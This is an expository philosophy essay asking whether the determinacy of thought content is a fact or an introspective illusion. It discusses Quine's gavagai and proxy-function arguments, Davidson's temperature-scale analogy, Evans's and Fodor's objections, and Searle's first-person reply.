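# Is the Determinacy of Thought a Fact or an Introspective Illusion?

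## What it means for a thought to have one definite content

Thoughts are about things. Someone who thinks that rabbits have tails is thinking about rabbits, and takes them to have tails. Philosophers of mind call this aboutness *intentionality*. The *content* of a thought is what the thought is about, together with what the thinker takes to be so about it. Beliefs, desires and perceptions have contents too, and many philosophers have tried to explain how a brain state could come to have one content and not another. A more basic question is whether a thought has one definite content in the first place.

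The standard example is thinking about a rabbit. A *rabbit stage* is a short slice of a rabbit's life, such as the rabbit during this particular second. An *undetached rabbit part* is an ear, a paw, a liver or any other part still attached to the rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa. They are still different things, because one rabbit has many parts and can live for years, while a stage is brief. White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, observes that people who think about rabbits find it clear that they are thinking of rabbits, and not of stages, parts or some either-or combination of these. The American philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson denied that there is a fact about which of these a person means, arguing that everything that could settle the question fits several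 interpretations equally well.

Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, states Quine and Davidson's claim precisely. An interpretation of a language assigns a thing to every name and a range of things to every predicate. It is correct if it fits all the facts that determine what the words mean. Reference is indeterminate if every language has indefinitely many correct interpretations that differ fundamentally from one another. Somebody who says that Gene Kelly was the greatest dancer ever would then be talking about Mount Everest on one correct interpretation and about Khrushchev's shoe on another. Nimtz extends the result from words to thoughts on the ground that what a person has said is just what the person has thought. Much of the resistance to Quine and Davidson starts by challenging this step, since a thinker might be able to draw on something that never shows in speech.

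A thought has *determinate* content when there is a fact about which of several rival interpretations of it is right. People's confidence that there is such a fact in their own case comes from introspection, a term with no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that few philosophers would give up: introspection yields judgments about mental states, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Many philosophers would add that it is direct, that it detects a state that was already there, or that it takes some special effort. A strict definition that included such additions would settle too much in advance. If people work out what they are thinking from their inner speech and circumstances, as they would work out a friend's thoughts, the strict definition would imply that they never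 introspect their thoughts. It is safer to use the word for whatever process people ordinarily use to form judgments about their own current mental states.

### What indeterminacy is not

Where content is indeterminate, there is no fact to discover. By contrast, nobody will ever know how many rabbits lived in England on the first day of 1400, but there was a definite number. *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection* attributes to Quine the view that no fact, "knowable or otherwise", makes one way of matching words to situations the correct one. Quine at first spoke of the "inscrutability" of reference, which suggests a hidden truth, but Nimtz notes that he later conceded "indeterminacy" would have been the better word.

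Indeterminacy is easily confused with ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth and still cannot tell whether its inhabitants think about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts. If only physical facts could settle the question, the Martian has missed nothing and the content is indeterminate. But if conscious experience settles it, and facts about experience are not physical facts, the Martian is merely ignorant. The story fits both possibilities, so it cannot by itself establish indeterminacy.

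Vagueness is harder to separate from indeterminacy, because it too may involve a missing fact. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether a man 180 centimetres tall counts as tall has no absolute answer. But vagueness causes trouble only in borderline cases. A man of two metres ten is clearly tall, whereas the choice between rabbits and rabbit stages arises even for a healthy rabbit in the middle of a lawn. Sharpening the borders of the word "rabbit" would not help, since the sharpened word would admit the same rival interpretations, so Quine's and Davidson's arguments would apply even if no words were vague. A vague thought can also be determinate in the relevant sense. McGinn, in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy*, points out that a word such as "bald" may determinately express a vague meaning. The meaning has blurred edges, but there is a fact that the word has that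 meaning.

A further confusion comes from a second philosophical use of "determinate", in which it means something like "more specific". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* gives the example of red, which is a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet. Someone who thinks that a door is red, without thinking of any particular shade, has left out a detail. The thought is still true if the door is scarlet or crimson and false if it is green, and there need be no rival interpretation on which it is about something else. Thoughts nearly always leave out details, but this has no bearing on whether their contents are definite.

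Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, also distinguishes indeterminate content from disjunctive content. Suppose that a theory cannot separate rabbits from rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts as the content of someone's concept. It may follow that there is no fact about which of them the concept represents, in which case its content is indeterminate. Or it may follow that the concept represents *rabbit or rabbit stage or undetached rabbit part*, which is a strange content but a definite one. Pitt finds both results unacceptable.

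### Two questions

The dispute is about whether thought is determinate and whether *felt determinacy*, the impression on reflection that one is thinking one definite thing, is evidence that it is. People tend to answer these two questions together.

Suppose that evolutionary history fixes the contents of thoughts, and that it makes a person's concept refer to rabbits rather than to their stages or parts. This person's thoughts about rabbits are then determinate. But nobody introspects evolutionary history, and the impression of definiteness might come from something else, such as the ease with which the word "rabbit" comes to mind. The same ease could accompany a thought with no definite content. If so, this person's impression is correct but is not evidence that their thoughts are determinate.

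Felt determinacy could also give people some reason to think their thoughts are definite, and stronger considerations could still show that they are not. Similarly, a straight stick half under water looks bent, which gives someone who has never heard of refraction a reason to believe that it is.

Showing that introspection is unreliable would therefore not establish that Quine was right. A sound argument for indeterminacy would still leave open how our thoughts come to seem determinate and whether we ever had reason to trust that impression.

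### Determinacy as a datum

Philosophers who answer yes to both questions often treat determinacy as a *datum*, something a theory of mind has to accommodate, just as a theory of the tides has to accommodate high water. On this view, a theory that implies nobody ever thinks about rabbits as opposed to rabbit stages is false, because people do. The claim has a stronger and a weaker version.

On the strong reading, determinacy is certain and no argument could make it reasonable to give it up, so any valid argument for indeterminacy must have a false premise. Terence Horgan and George Graham come close to this view when they write that determinacy "is just obvious". Pautz quotes the remark in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* and doubts that introspection could deliver certainty on so theoretical an issue. Pitt also comes close to the strong reading. He holds that the facts about intentionality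 known from the first-person perspective are "more secure than a commitment to naturalism" (here, the demand that mental phenomena be explained in terms of natural science), and that no account that leaves them out can be adequate. But he does not hold that people are infallible about their experience. Pitt argues that an experience may be exactly as it appears and a judgment about it may still go wrong through carelessness or inattention, just as people make mistakes about necessary truths in mathematics. Once the judgment and the experience are separated in this way, the certainty of having the experience does not automatically extend to the judgment that its content is determinate.

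On the weak reading, determinacy is a starting point that further argument could overturn. People are entitled to believe that they think about rabbits until someone gives them sufficient reason to doubt it. A critic therefore needs an argument for indeterminacy and, ideally, an explanation of why thought seems so definite if it is not.

An even weaker sense of "data", common in cognitive science, drops the claim about theories of content. In this approach, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett named heterophenomenology, the investigator collects people's reports about their minds and takes none of them at face value. When a report conflicts with the best model built from behavioural and neural evidence, the investigator accepts the model over the report, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection*. The datum is then that people say, and believe, that their thoughts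 are definite. A theory that denied determinacy would account for all the data if it explained why people say this.

### From determinacy to conscious experience

How much depends on the choice between these readings is clearest in an argument from Graham, Horgan and John Tienson's "Consciousness and Intentionality" (2007). They belong to a group of philosophers who hold that conscious experience is the ultimate source of all aboutness. The argument turns on *cognitive phenomenology*, the supposed experience of thinking itself, over and above any images, inner speech, bodily sensations or emotions that come with it. What it is like to think "Lo, a rabbit", they write, differs from what it is like to think "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". Pautz reconstructs their reasoning in five steps:

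1. In general, there are determinate facts about what people believe and mean.
2. Physical facts could not determinately fix what people believe and mean.
3. If physical facts could not do it, only cognitive phenomenology could.
4. So there are determinate facts about belief and meaning only if cognitive phenomenology fixes them.
5. So cognitive phenomenology fixes what people believe and mean.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is over the premises. The case that physical facts don't give a thought one definite content draws partly on the rabbit example. According to causal theories of content, a mental representation is about whatever causes it in the appropriate way. But White explains that a rabbit's stages and undetached parts also cause whatever the rabbit causes in an observer. Theories that appeal to biological function have the same problem: if evolution preserved a brain mechanism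 because it detected rabbits, it equally preserved a detector of undetached rabbit parts.

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein gives another example, from arithmetic. The function "quus" agrees with addition for all the numbers people can compute with and diverges from it for larger ones. What makes it true that someone who adds two and two believes that two *plus* two is four, and not that two *quus* two is four? The person's dispositions to give answers don't settle this, because they cover only numbers for which the two functions agree. Pautz calls this the problem of finitude and considers Quine's problem about rabbits similar.

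Pautz accepts that these problems are serious but thinks the argument fails. Philosophers have offered many physicalist solutions, and Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute each one nor give a reason why all must fail. Cognitive phenomenology is also not the only alternative. One could follow the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano and treat aboutness as a basic feature of the mind that has no further explanation, in which case content could be determinate without any special experience of thinking. Or ordinary *sensory* experience, together with the roles that mental states play in a person's reasoning and behaviour, might be enough. Pautz holds this last view, and White has tried to supply some of the mechanism. Attention binds visible features into single objects, so one way of attending to a rabbit could make the whole enduring animal stand out while another would pick out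 its parts, much as attention can switch the duck-rabbit figure from duck to rabbit. This account covers perception, and White leaves for later the task of showing how definiteness would pass from perception to thought.

All of these replies keep the premise that content is determinate. Graham, Horgan and Tienson have granted that the physical facts, including behaviour, brain activity and causal history, fit several interpretations equally well, so they can hardly cite any of those facts as evidence that one interpretation is right. The consequences of denying the premise might lend it some support, since without determinate reference, as Nimtz puts it, "we are sort of losing the world", but an unwelcome conclusion is mainly a reason to check the reasoning that led to it. The only other support is the thinker's own impression of thinking definitely about rabbits. The argument takes its opening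 premise from that impression, so it can be no more secure than the impression is.

On the strong reading, nobody could reasonably doubt that thought is determinate, and a surprising conclusion about consciousness follows. On the weak reading, what the conclusion commits us to counts against the premise. If experience fixes contents that all the physical facts together leave open, then experience is something beyond the physical. Graham, Horgan and Tienson allow that their position may amount to dualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on phenomenal intentionality, anyone who thinks physicalism about the mind is well motivated can be expected to resist. A physicalist who is sure of determinacy will conclude that physical facts must fix content, even if nobody has yet worked out how.

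Without the opening premise, the argument gets only as far as its fourth step, the claim that thought is determinate only if cognitive phenomenology makes it so. Quine could accept that claim, and someone who doubts that cognitive phenomenology exists could use it to argue for indeterminacy. The standard complaint against causal theories, that they cannot distinguish thoughts about rabbits from thoughts about rabbit stages, would also fail if no fact settles which of the two a thought is about.

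The premise might also hold for only some beliefs. Pautz raises the possibility that some beliefs, such as immediate perceptual beliefs about a tomato seen in good light, have determinate contents because they are closely tied to sensory experience, while beliefs about electrons or arithmetic are radically indeterminate. The premise would then fail for much of science and mathematics. And since sensory experience would already explain why the other beliefs are determinate, the argument would no longer give any reason to believe in a separate experience of thinking.

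## How Quine and Davidson reach indeterminacy, even for their own words

Quine's case against determinate content starts with other people's words and later extends to the thinker's own. In 1960 he imagined a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has contacted. The linguist has no interpreter and knows no related language. Quine called this task *radical translation*. Because there are no earlier translations to draw on, the linguist has to base every conclusion on what the speakers do and what is happening around them at the time.

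A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Listening alone won't confirm it. Suppose the language also has a word for animals. Speakers volunteer one word at a time, so they never use that word on the same occasions as "Gavagai", and a linguist who only listened would have no sign that it also applies to rabbits. The linguist therefore has to say the words as questions in various situations and note whether speakers agree. To learn which answer means yes, the linguist can repeat speakers' own remarks back to them, since people mostly agree with what they have just said.

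The answers reveal what Quine called *stimulus meaning*. The stimulus meaning of a sentence is the class of stimulations, such as patterns of light reaching the eye, that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, together with the class that would prompt dissent. Quine defined it in terms of stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would also prompt assent. The stimulation must bring about the assent, not just be present when the speaker gives it. A speaker who knows that a neighbour is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence that reports this, whatever is in view, but needs to see a rabbit before assenting to "Gavagai?".

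In *Quine's Indeterminacy*, George (2014) argues that Quine never managed to explain what assent is. Quine needed it to be observable, so it could not be inner agreement. He once suggested identifying it with muscle activity, but people don't observe each other's muscle fibres in ordinary conversation. This is a serious difficulty for Quine because his argument assumes a sharp line between public evidence and whatever else people take meaning to be, and if assent is partly mental, the evidence already includes something mental.

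### Why the evidence leaves "gavagai" open

Suppose speakers say yes to "Gavagai?" exactly when an English speaker would say yes to "Rabbit?". The linguist then has a good translation of "Gavagai" as a one-word sentence. But what the word refers to is still unclear, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and at undetached rabbit parts.

Further questions would not settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit parts, because the linguist has to translate the words in those questions too. Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then to its tail, and asks in the local language whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the expression used in the question means "is the same as", a yes suggests that "gavagai" refers to the whole animal, since an ear and a tail are different parts. But another linguist might translate that expression as "is part of the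 same animal as", and then yes is the right answer if gavagais are rabbit parts. The word for "one" can be handled in the same way, so that a speaker who reports one gavagai in the grass is counting a single connected group of parts. Quine called these decisions about identity, plurals and number *analytical hypotheses*. Speakers' answers test a whole set of them together, so a linguist can keep an odd translation of "gavagai" by changing the translation of the words used to test it.

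One of Quine's two conclusions, the *indeterminacy of translation*, concerns whole sentences. Two translation manuals can both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that nobody would call equivalent. *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection* gives a deliberately exaggerated example. Two linguists prepare manuals on opposite sides of a village and then talk to the same man by a campfire. All three enjoy an intelligent conversation, but afterwards one linguist believes they discussed the man's religion and the other believes they discussed particle physics.

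The *inscrutability of reference* is the claim that even if every sentence had a settled translation, it would remain open which things the words in it stand for. "Gavagai" illustrates this, because the competing manuals agree about when it is correct to say it. Applied to thought, inscrutability threatens the idea that a person is thinking about rabbits in particular. The indeterminacy of translation goes further and threatens the idea that there is one definite thing the person believes.

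Both conclusions are stronger than the claim that the evidence is insufficient. Scientific theories also go beyond the evidence, but Quine did not infer that there are no facts about molecules. As George explains, Quine held that a clear hypothesis about hidden events in nature is true or false even if no observation could decide it. But he thought that claims about reference describe no hidden events. On his view, to say that a foreign word refers to rabbits is only to choose a manual that translates it as "rabbit". If several manuals fit the behaviour equally well, no further fact makes one of them right.

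McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, denies that meaning is special in this way. Electrons and protons might be swapping charges from moment to moment without any observable effect, but physicists ignore this possibility because it is reasonable to assume that nature is uniform. Other people have the same senses and needs as we do, so it is just as reasonable to assume that they mean what we mean. This is a good answer to the worry that foreigners secretly mean rabbit parts, but Quine claims that no hidden fact settles what they mean. The appeal to uniformity assumes that there are determinate meanings, just as there are charges. It also shows at most that other people mean the same as we do, which leaves open whether *we* determinately mean rabbits.

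### Flopsy, the hutch and the carrot

McGinn also complains that Quine's considerations apply only to a few kinds of word and do not make colour words or mathematical language indeterminate. Quine's second argument covers names and predicates of every kind. Reynolds calls it Quine's favourite in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*. The argument uses a *proxy function*, a one-to-one mapping that assigns each object another object as its stand-in.

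Suppose a world contains only a rabbit called Flopsy, a hutch and a carrot, with Flopsy in the hutch and the carrot outside. The proxy function maps Flopsy to the hutch, the hutch to the carrot, and the carrot to Flopsy. We can then reinterpret the language so that each name refers to the proxy of what it used to refer to, and each predicate is true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of.

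| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flopsy" | Flopsy | the hutch |
| "the hutch" | the hutch | the carrot |
| "the carrot" | the carrot | Flopsy |
| "is a rabbit" | true of Flopsy | true of the hutch |
| "is wooden" | true of the hutch | true of the carrot |
| "is in" | true of Flopsy and the hutch, in that order | true of the hutch and the carrot, in that order |

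"Flopsy is a rabbit" is still true on the new interpretation, because "Flopsy" now refers to the hutch and "is a rabbit" is true of the hutch. "The carrot is a rabbit" is still false, because "the carrot" now refers to Flopsy and "is a rabbit" is no longer true of Flopsy. "Flopsy is in the hutch" is still true, because "is in" now holds between the hutch and the carrot.

The result is general. A simple sentence says that some predicate is true of some object *x*. On the new interpretation, it says that the reassigned predicate is true of *f*(*x*), where *f* is the proxy function, and the reassignment guarantees that this holds exactly when the original did. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because their components do. "Something is wooden" keeps its truth value because every object is the proxy of something, so the new interpretation leaves no object out.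 Because *f* never gives two objects the same proxy, *x* is identical to *y* exactly when *f*(*x*) is identical to *f*(*y*). "Is the same as" can therefore keep its ordinary meaning, and counts are preserved too. If "is a rabbit" is true of exactly one thing on one interpretation, it is true of exactly one thing on the other.

The two interpretations also continue to agree when the world changes. On the new interpretation, one stand-in "is in" another if the object the first stands in for is inside the object the second stands in for. If Flopsy hops out, "Flopsy is in the hutch" becomes false on both interpretations at the same moment. A speaker's yes and no answers therefore give no reason to prefer the usual interpretation over the new one.

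One objection is that people learned the name "Flopsy" from encounters with a rabbit, not a hutch. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, notes that anyone who thinks reference depends on causal connections can reject such reassignments. Some defenders answer that the proxy function also reinterprets the word "cause", so the sentence "'Flopsy' refers to what causes its use" remains true after the reassignment. David Lewis replied that the requirement is for reference to follow the actual causes, which the truth of a sentence about causes does not ensure. Lewis's reply seems right if there is a causal requirement, and an argument from speech behaviour alone cannot rule one out. But White pointed out that even a causal requirement would not exclude rabbit parts as referents.

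### White rabbits and rabbits' ears

Reading "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" raises a separate problem, because a rabbit has many parts and no one-to-one mapping takes each rabbit to its parts. Flopsy's two ears are different objects, yet speakers say there is one gavagai in the hutch. A defender of this reading therefore has to reinterpret identity and number words, which the proxy function left unchanged. Williams doubts that anyone could formally prove that such readings agree with the usual one on every sentence. The defender must instead go through the language's constructions one by one and show how each would work.

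Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that some of them would not. Consider a brown rabbit with one white foot, which nobody would describe as a white rabbit. If "rabbit" is true of undetached rabbit parts, what is "white" true of? Williams lays out Evans's options:

- If "white" is true of white things, then the foot is both white and a "rabbit", so speakers should say that there is a white rabbit.
- If "white" is true only of the parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" comes out right but "white house" comes out wrong.
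- If "white" is true of the parts of any white thing, both phrases seem to work, but the foot is itself a white thing and the toes are parts of it. The brown rabbit again counts as white.

Jerry Fodor added a related case in 1993. If "rabbit" is true of the undetached parts of rabbits and "ear" is true of the undetached parts of ears, then both words are true of the undetached parts of a rabbit's ear. Speakers should therefore accept that something is both a rabbit and an ear, but they don't.

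A follower of Quine can answer by reinterpreting how words combine. Evans and Fodor assume that "white rabbit" is true of whatever "white" and "rabbit" are each true of. Suppose instead that it is true of the parts of any rabbit that is white overall, and that "white house" is true of the parts of any house that is white overall. The white foot of a brown rabbit is then not a "white rabbit". Similarly, "is both a rabbit and an ear" can be interpreted as true only of the parts of something that is both a rabbit and an ear, and no such thing exists.

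Williams carries this out in detail, constructing interpretations for a sizeable fragment of English. In one of them, "rabbit" is true of point-sized parts of rabbits, and an additional relation connects the points that belong to the same animal. In another, it is true of momentary rabbit stages, and "a rabbit was running" is true if an earlier stage ran. Some sentences need special rules. For example, reading *War and Peace* takes longer than an instant, so the stage interpretation needs a rule that evaluates the predicate in "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" over a whole stretch of time.

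The odd readings survive the counterexamples, but they become complicated. According to Williams, Evans's more basic objection was that Quine had overlooked simplicity as a constraint on theories of meaning. If there is a fact about what a speaker means, simplicity may be a guide to it, as it is in physics, and the rabbit-part reading is probably false. Quine agreed that linguists should prefer the simple translation manual, but he thought the preference was their own contribution, and that it settles a practical question where there is no fact to discover.

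### Taking the mother tongue at face value

The same indeterminacy arises between speakers of one language. George asks us to imagine Smith, who speaks English and is disposed to use every word just as Quine was. Quine would normally have translated Smith's "rabbit" by his own "rabbit". But a translation manual that paired it with a different expression, and compensated elsewhere, would also have fitted everything Smith says and does. Smith could have reinterpreted Quine's words in the same way. Quine held that everything relevant to meaning shows in public behaviour, so he could not claim that his own case included a private fact that Smith's lacked. In "Ontological Relativity" he accepted that reference is inscrutable in one's own language too.

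This creates a regress. If someone asks what "rabbit" refers to, the answer consists of more words, and the same question arises about those. Quine stopped the regress by taking the mother tongue at face value and using its words without translating them. *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection* describes this as translating one's own language into itself word for word. Other translation manuals from English to English exist, but using one would be extremely tedious, and nobody has a reason to try as long as communication goes smoothly.

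In later work Quine seemed to exempt himself from indeterminacy. In a passage that George quotes, he wrote that there is no fact of the matter about anybody's ontology, then added, "Any man's, that is to say, except ourselves." He now called reference within the home language "unproblematic but trivial". On George's account, "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is as obvious and uninformative as "'Rabbits are herbivores' is true if and only if rabbits are herbivores". Speakers accept it because of how they use quotation marks and the word "refers", not because they have looked inward and found a link between the word and the animal. Someone who asks whether "rabbit" *really* refers to rabbits, and wants more than the trivial answer, is asking how to translate the word, and that question again has many correct answers.

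A speaker's confidence in "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is therefore no evidence for the usual interpretation. A proxy function that reassigns the quoted word also reassigns the word "rabbits", so the sentence is true under either interpretation. Searle found it absurd to deny a difference between the interpretations that was plain to him whenever he used the words. But if Quine was right, a speaker would say the same thing just as confidently whichever interpretation we adopted.

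### Davidson's two thermometers

Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, accepts the inscrutability of reference but denies that it makes thoughts unreal or prevents people from knowing what they think. His example is the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy". On one interpretation, "Rome" refers to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of Italian cities. On another, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and the predicate is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Both interpretations make the sentence true in exactly the same circumstances, and Davidson considers both correct.

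Davidson compares the two interpretations to two temperature scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that the air has two temperatures or none. The numbers record how warm things are relative to one another, and different sets of numbers do this equally well. When we report what others think, we use our own sentences as we use the numbers. Our sentences stand in logical relations to one another and are true or false depending on how the world is, and a person's beliefs have a matching structure. We only have to keep to one scale, because somebody who interpreted "Rome" in the first way and "is a city in Italy" in the second would turn a true sentence into a false one. George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, quotes Davidson as saying that once Quine has weaned us from "the myth of meanings" we can ask what is invariant, which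 here means what all the correct interpretations have in common.

Many people will feel that a thought cannot be indeterminate in this way, because the thinker has a particular content in mind. Davidson traces this feeling to a picture of belief that grammar suggests. "Paul believes that rabbits have tails" seems to relate Paul to an object, the proposition that rabbits have tails. On this picture, the object is before Paul's mind, and he knows what he thinks by recognising it. Two different objects would then mean two different thoughts, and Paul would have to know which he had. But a thinker could mistake any object for another, because every object has endlessly many properties, and in the right circumstances ignorance of any one of them can count as not knowing which object it is.

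Davidson proposes that the person who describes a belief supplies its object. We can truly say that Sebastian believes Naples is north of San Francisco even if he knows no English and has never met our sentence. We report weights with numbers, though the numbers are not inside the things we weigh. Similarly, we identify beliefs with sentences or propositions, and the believer need not have these in mind, so it doesn't matter if several would identify the same belief equally well.

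This leaves the question of how people know what they think, if they don't inspect an inner object. Davidson uses the term *first-person authority* for our presumption that people are right when they say what they currently believe or want, but not when they describe other people's minds. The presumption can be defeated, since people deceive themselves and make mistakes.

Davidson explains it with the sentence "Wagner died happy". Suppose a speaker sincerely asserts it, and speaker and hearer both know that the speaker holds it true and knows what it means. The speaker then knows what he believes, but the hearer may not, because the hearer still has to work out what the speaker means by the words. We still need to explain why we presume that speakers know what their own words mean. Davidson asks us to picture two people trying to communicate without a common language. The speaker can only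 apply sounds consistently to things they can both notice, and the hearer can rely only on the resulting pattern. If there is a pattern, it fixes what the words mean. It makes no sense to suppose that the speaker is using them wrongly most of the time, because there is no other standard for using them correctly.

Davidson explains people's authority about what they mean without assuming that they have a special view of their own minds. His explanation also limits that authority. In Davidson's view, a speaker who says "I mean Rome, and not the area 100 miles south of it" is correct, but has learned only that the two phrases are not interchangeable in the speaker's own language, which is equally true on both interpretations. Davidson does not regard this as a gap in self-knowledge, because he thinks there is no further fact for the speaker to miss.

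### Is Davidson's indeterminacy too mild to matter?

Davidson finds less indeterminacy than Quine did. Quine thought that patterns of assent and dissent reveal a language's words for "and", "or" and "not". Davidson thinks that they also reveal its equivalents of "all" and "some" and its devices of cross-reference, so that the internal structure of simple sentences is fixed. This seems to make the rabbit-part reading hard to sustain, because that reading depends on reinterpreting such devices. It does not affect proxy functions. Davidson also believes that interpreters can often work out what theoretical sentences mean by observing what a speaker counts as evidence for them.

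The temperature comparison fits some of the remaining cases better than others. Davidson reports that he often calls things green that other people call blue. Either he is wrong about the colours or he uses the words slightly differently, and there may be no way to decide, because an interpreter can accommodate either account by adjusting other parts of the interpretation. Some of his statements are false on one account and true on the other, whereas switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius never makes a correct reading incorrect. Davidson concedes that the comparison is also flawed because people can agree on the properties of numbers before they measure anything, but cannot agree on what their sentences mean before interpreting each other. Dennett, who sided with Quine on indeterminacy, complained that the comparison made beliefs too real.

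Davidson's view conflicts with only part of felt determinacy. Thinking about rabbits seems different from thinking about rabbit stages, and Davidson can agree that it is, because the thinker does not treat "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" as interchangeable and draws different conclusions with them. But people also have the impression that they are thinking about rabbits, and that an interpretation on which they are thinking about something else would be wrong. Davidson rejects this, saying that there is no telling "what someone is thinking about". He means that no fact singles out one of the rival interpretations, so content is indeterminate.

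Davidson would answer that his interpretations conflict no more than 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius do. Any appearance of conflict between the temperatures disappears once someone understands the two scales. But a person can follow every step of the Rome example and still think that one interpretation gets the thought wrong, because Rome and the countryside to its south are different places. Davidson responds that individual words only help determine when sentences are true, so there is no further relation of aboutness for an interpretation to get wrong. If he is right, the lingering impression is a mistake that needs explaining. But if the impression is evidence, it counts against his modest version of indeterminacy as well as Quine's.

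## Searle's objection that he knows what he means

Many people who follow Davidson's Rome example still feel that one of the two interpretations gets the thought wrong. The American philosopher John Searle agreed with them, and thought that this was enough to refute Quine. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, which he published in 1987, Searle grants that Quine's conclusion follows from his starting point. He then argues that the conclusion is absurd, so the starting point must be false:

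1. The facts about what people mean are all facts about which sounds they are disposed to make in response to which stimulations.
2. Those facts do not settle whether a speaker who says "rabbit" means rabbits or rabbit stages.
3. So there is no fact about which of these a speaker means, even when the speaker is oneself.
4. But there is such a fact, as each of us knows from our own case.
5. So step 1 is false.

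Quine stopped at step 3. Searle added step 4, where the evidence comes from the first person. Simon Blackburn had made a similar complaint in 1984. Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority* reports that Blackburn allowed that indeterminacy might trouble a "bleak physicalistic outsider" looking at him, but insisted that he knew what he meant when he said that rabbits are good to eat. Blackburn wanted to confine indeterminacy to translation, while Searle wanted to give up the behaviourism in step 1.

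Quine did not deny that something goes on inside speakers between a stimulus and what they say in response. According to Paul Gregory's *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Quine left it out of a theory of meaning because nobody can observe it and because it varies between people who understand each other perfectly well. Quine compared speakers of one language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with twigs that run differently inside each bush.

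These are reasons not to study the inner processes, but they don't show that the processes have no bearing on what people mean, a point Searle uses effectively. According to *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020), a lecture handout on his paper, Searle holds that Quine never proved there are no inner meanings, because Quine had excluded them from the start. The linguist Noam Chomsky had objected that translation goes beyond the evidence only in the way physics does. If there are psychological facts about meaning, Chomsky was right, and a linguist who cannot choose between two translation manuals simply doesn't know which one is correct.

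Hossein Khani replies that Quine could not drop his behaviourism, because it came from his physicalism, the view that nothing changes without some change in the physical world. On this reply, Searle is asking for facts about meaning over and above the physical ones. That does not follow, because events in the brain are physical but are not dispositions to say yes or no. Someone can therefore reject step 1 and still hold that physical facts fix what people mean. Quine did believe that the physical facts as a whole fit more than one translation manual, but the story of the linguist and the rabbit does not establish this, because it concerns only behaviour.

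Hossein Khani also objects that if meanings were definite in one's own language, they would be definite in everyone's, and Quine's indeterminacy would be only a lack of evidence. Searle would agree, since that is the conclusion he wants. A further objection appeals to Quine's rule that we may talk about a kind of thing only if we can say when two of them are the same. Physical objects are the same if they fill the same stretch of space and time, but the only criterion for meanings is correct translation, which is what is in dispute. Searle doesn't need a criterion, however, just as people could tell that one bath was warmer than another long before anyone could define equal temperature.

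So the argument depends on step 4, and on what kind of knowledge Searle has of his own meaning.

### Henri and Pierre

Searle supports step 4 with an example. John says in English, "There's a rabbit there." Henri translates this into French as "Il y a un stade de lapin là-bas" ("There is a rabbit stage over there"). Pierre translates it as "Il y a une partie de lapin là-bas" ("There is a rabbit part over there"). Searle thinks both translators are mistaken, because John meant neither of these things.

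Quine compared reference to motion, which is always relative to something. A car can be moving relative to the road and at rest relative to a truck beside it, and once we have said so, there is nothing more to ask about its motion. Searle thinks reference is different, because we can still ask what John meant after we have described Henri's translation and Pierre's.

*Objections to Quine and Davidson* argues that the example is too easy because we already know how to translate "stade" and "partie". The French sentences look wrong because we judge them by the ordinary dictionary. The handout adds that the relativity of motion was not obvious either until Galileo pointed it out. Someone told that their speed is 5 miles per hour in one frame and 0 in another could protest, "I know that my speed is 25 miles per hour." So we can feel that a further question remains even when there isn't one.

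The example is also unfair to Quine because Henri has translated only one sentence. A complete manual would adjust the words for identity and number to match that translation. If John adds that this is the same rabbit he saw yesterday, Henri would have to translate him as saying that this stage belongs to the same animal as yesterday's stage. A French listener would then look for the right animal in the right place. Searle could still insist that Henri had misreported John, but he could no longer cite a mistake that any bilingual person would notice.

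Searle has another argument for step 4. If the indeterminacy thesis were true, he writes, "we would not even be able to understand its formulation". To follow Quine, we have to see that rabbits and rabbit stages are different things. Searle thinks that if there were no fact about which of them our words refer to, the two expressions would seem to us to mean the same thing, and we could not make sense of the claim that both translations are correct.

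Gregory, who at first found this convincing, answers that we need only notice a difference between the two expressions within our own language. Suppose the foreign language has a second word, "gavagug". One manual translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" and "gavagug" as "rabbit stage". Another translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and "gavagug" as "rabbit". The two words differ in reference under both manuals, though the things they refer to change from one manual to the other. Proxy functions also preserve such differences, because a one-to-one reassignment never gives the same referent to expressions that referred to different things. People can therefore notice a real difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage", and use it to understand Quine, even if there is no fact about which things either expression refers to.

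### "I mean Flopsy, and not the hutch"

We would naturally report the knowledge in step 4 by saying "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits, and not rabbit stages." Followers of Quine can agree that this sentence is true. Their main reply to Searle is that it would be true whichever interpretation of the speaker we adopted.

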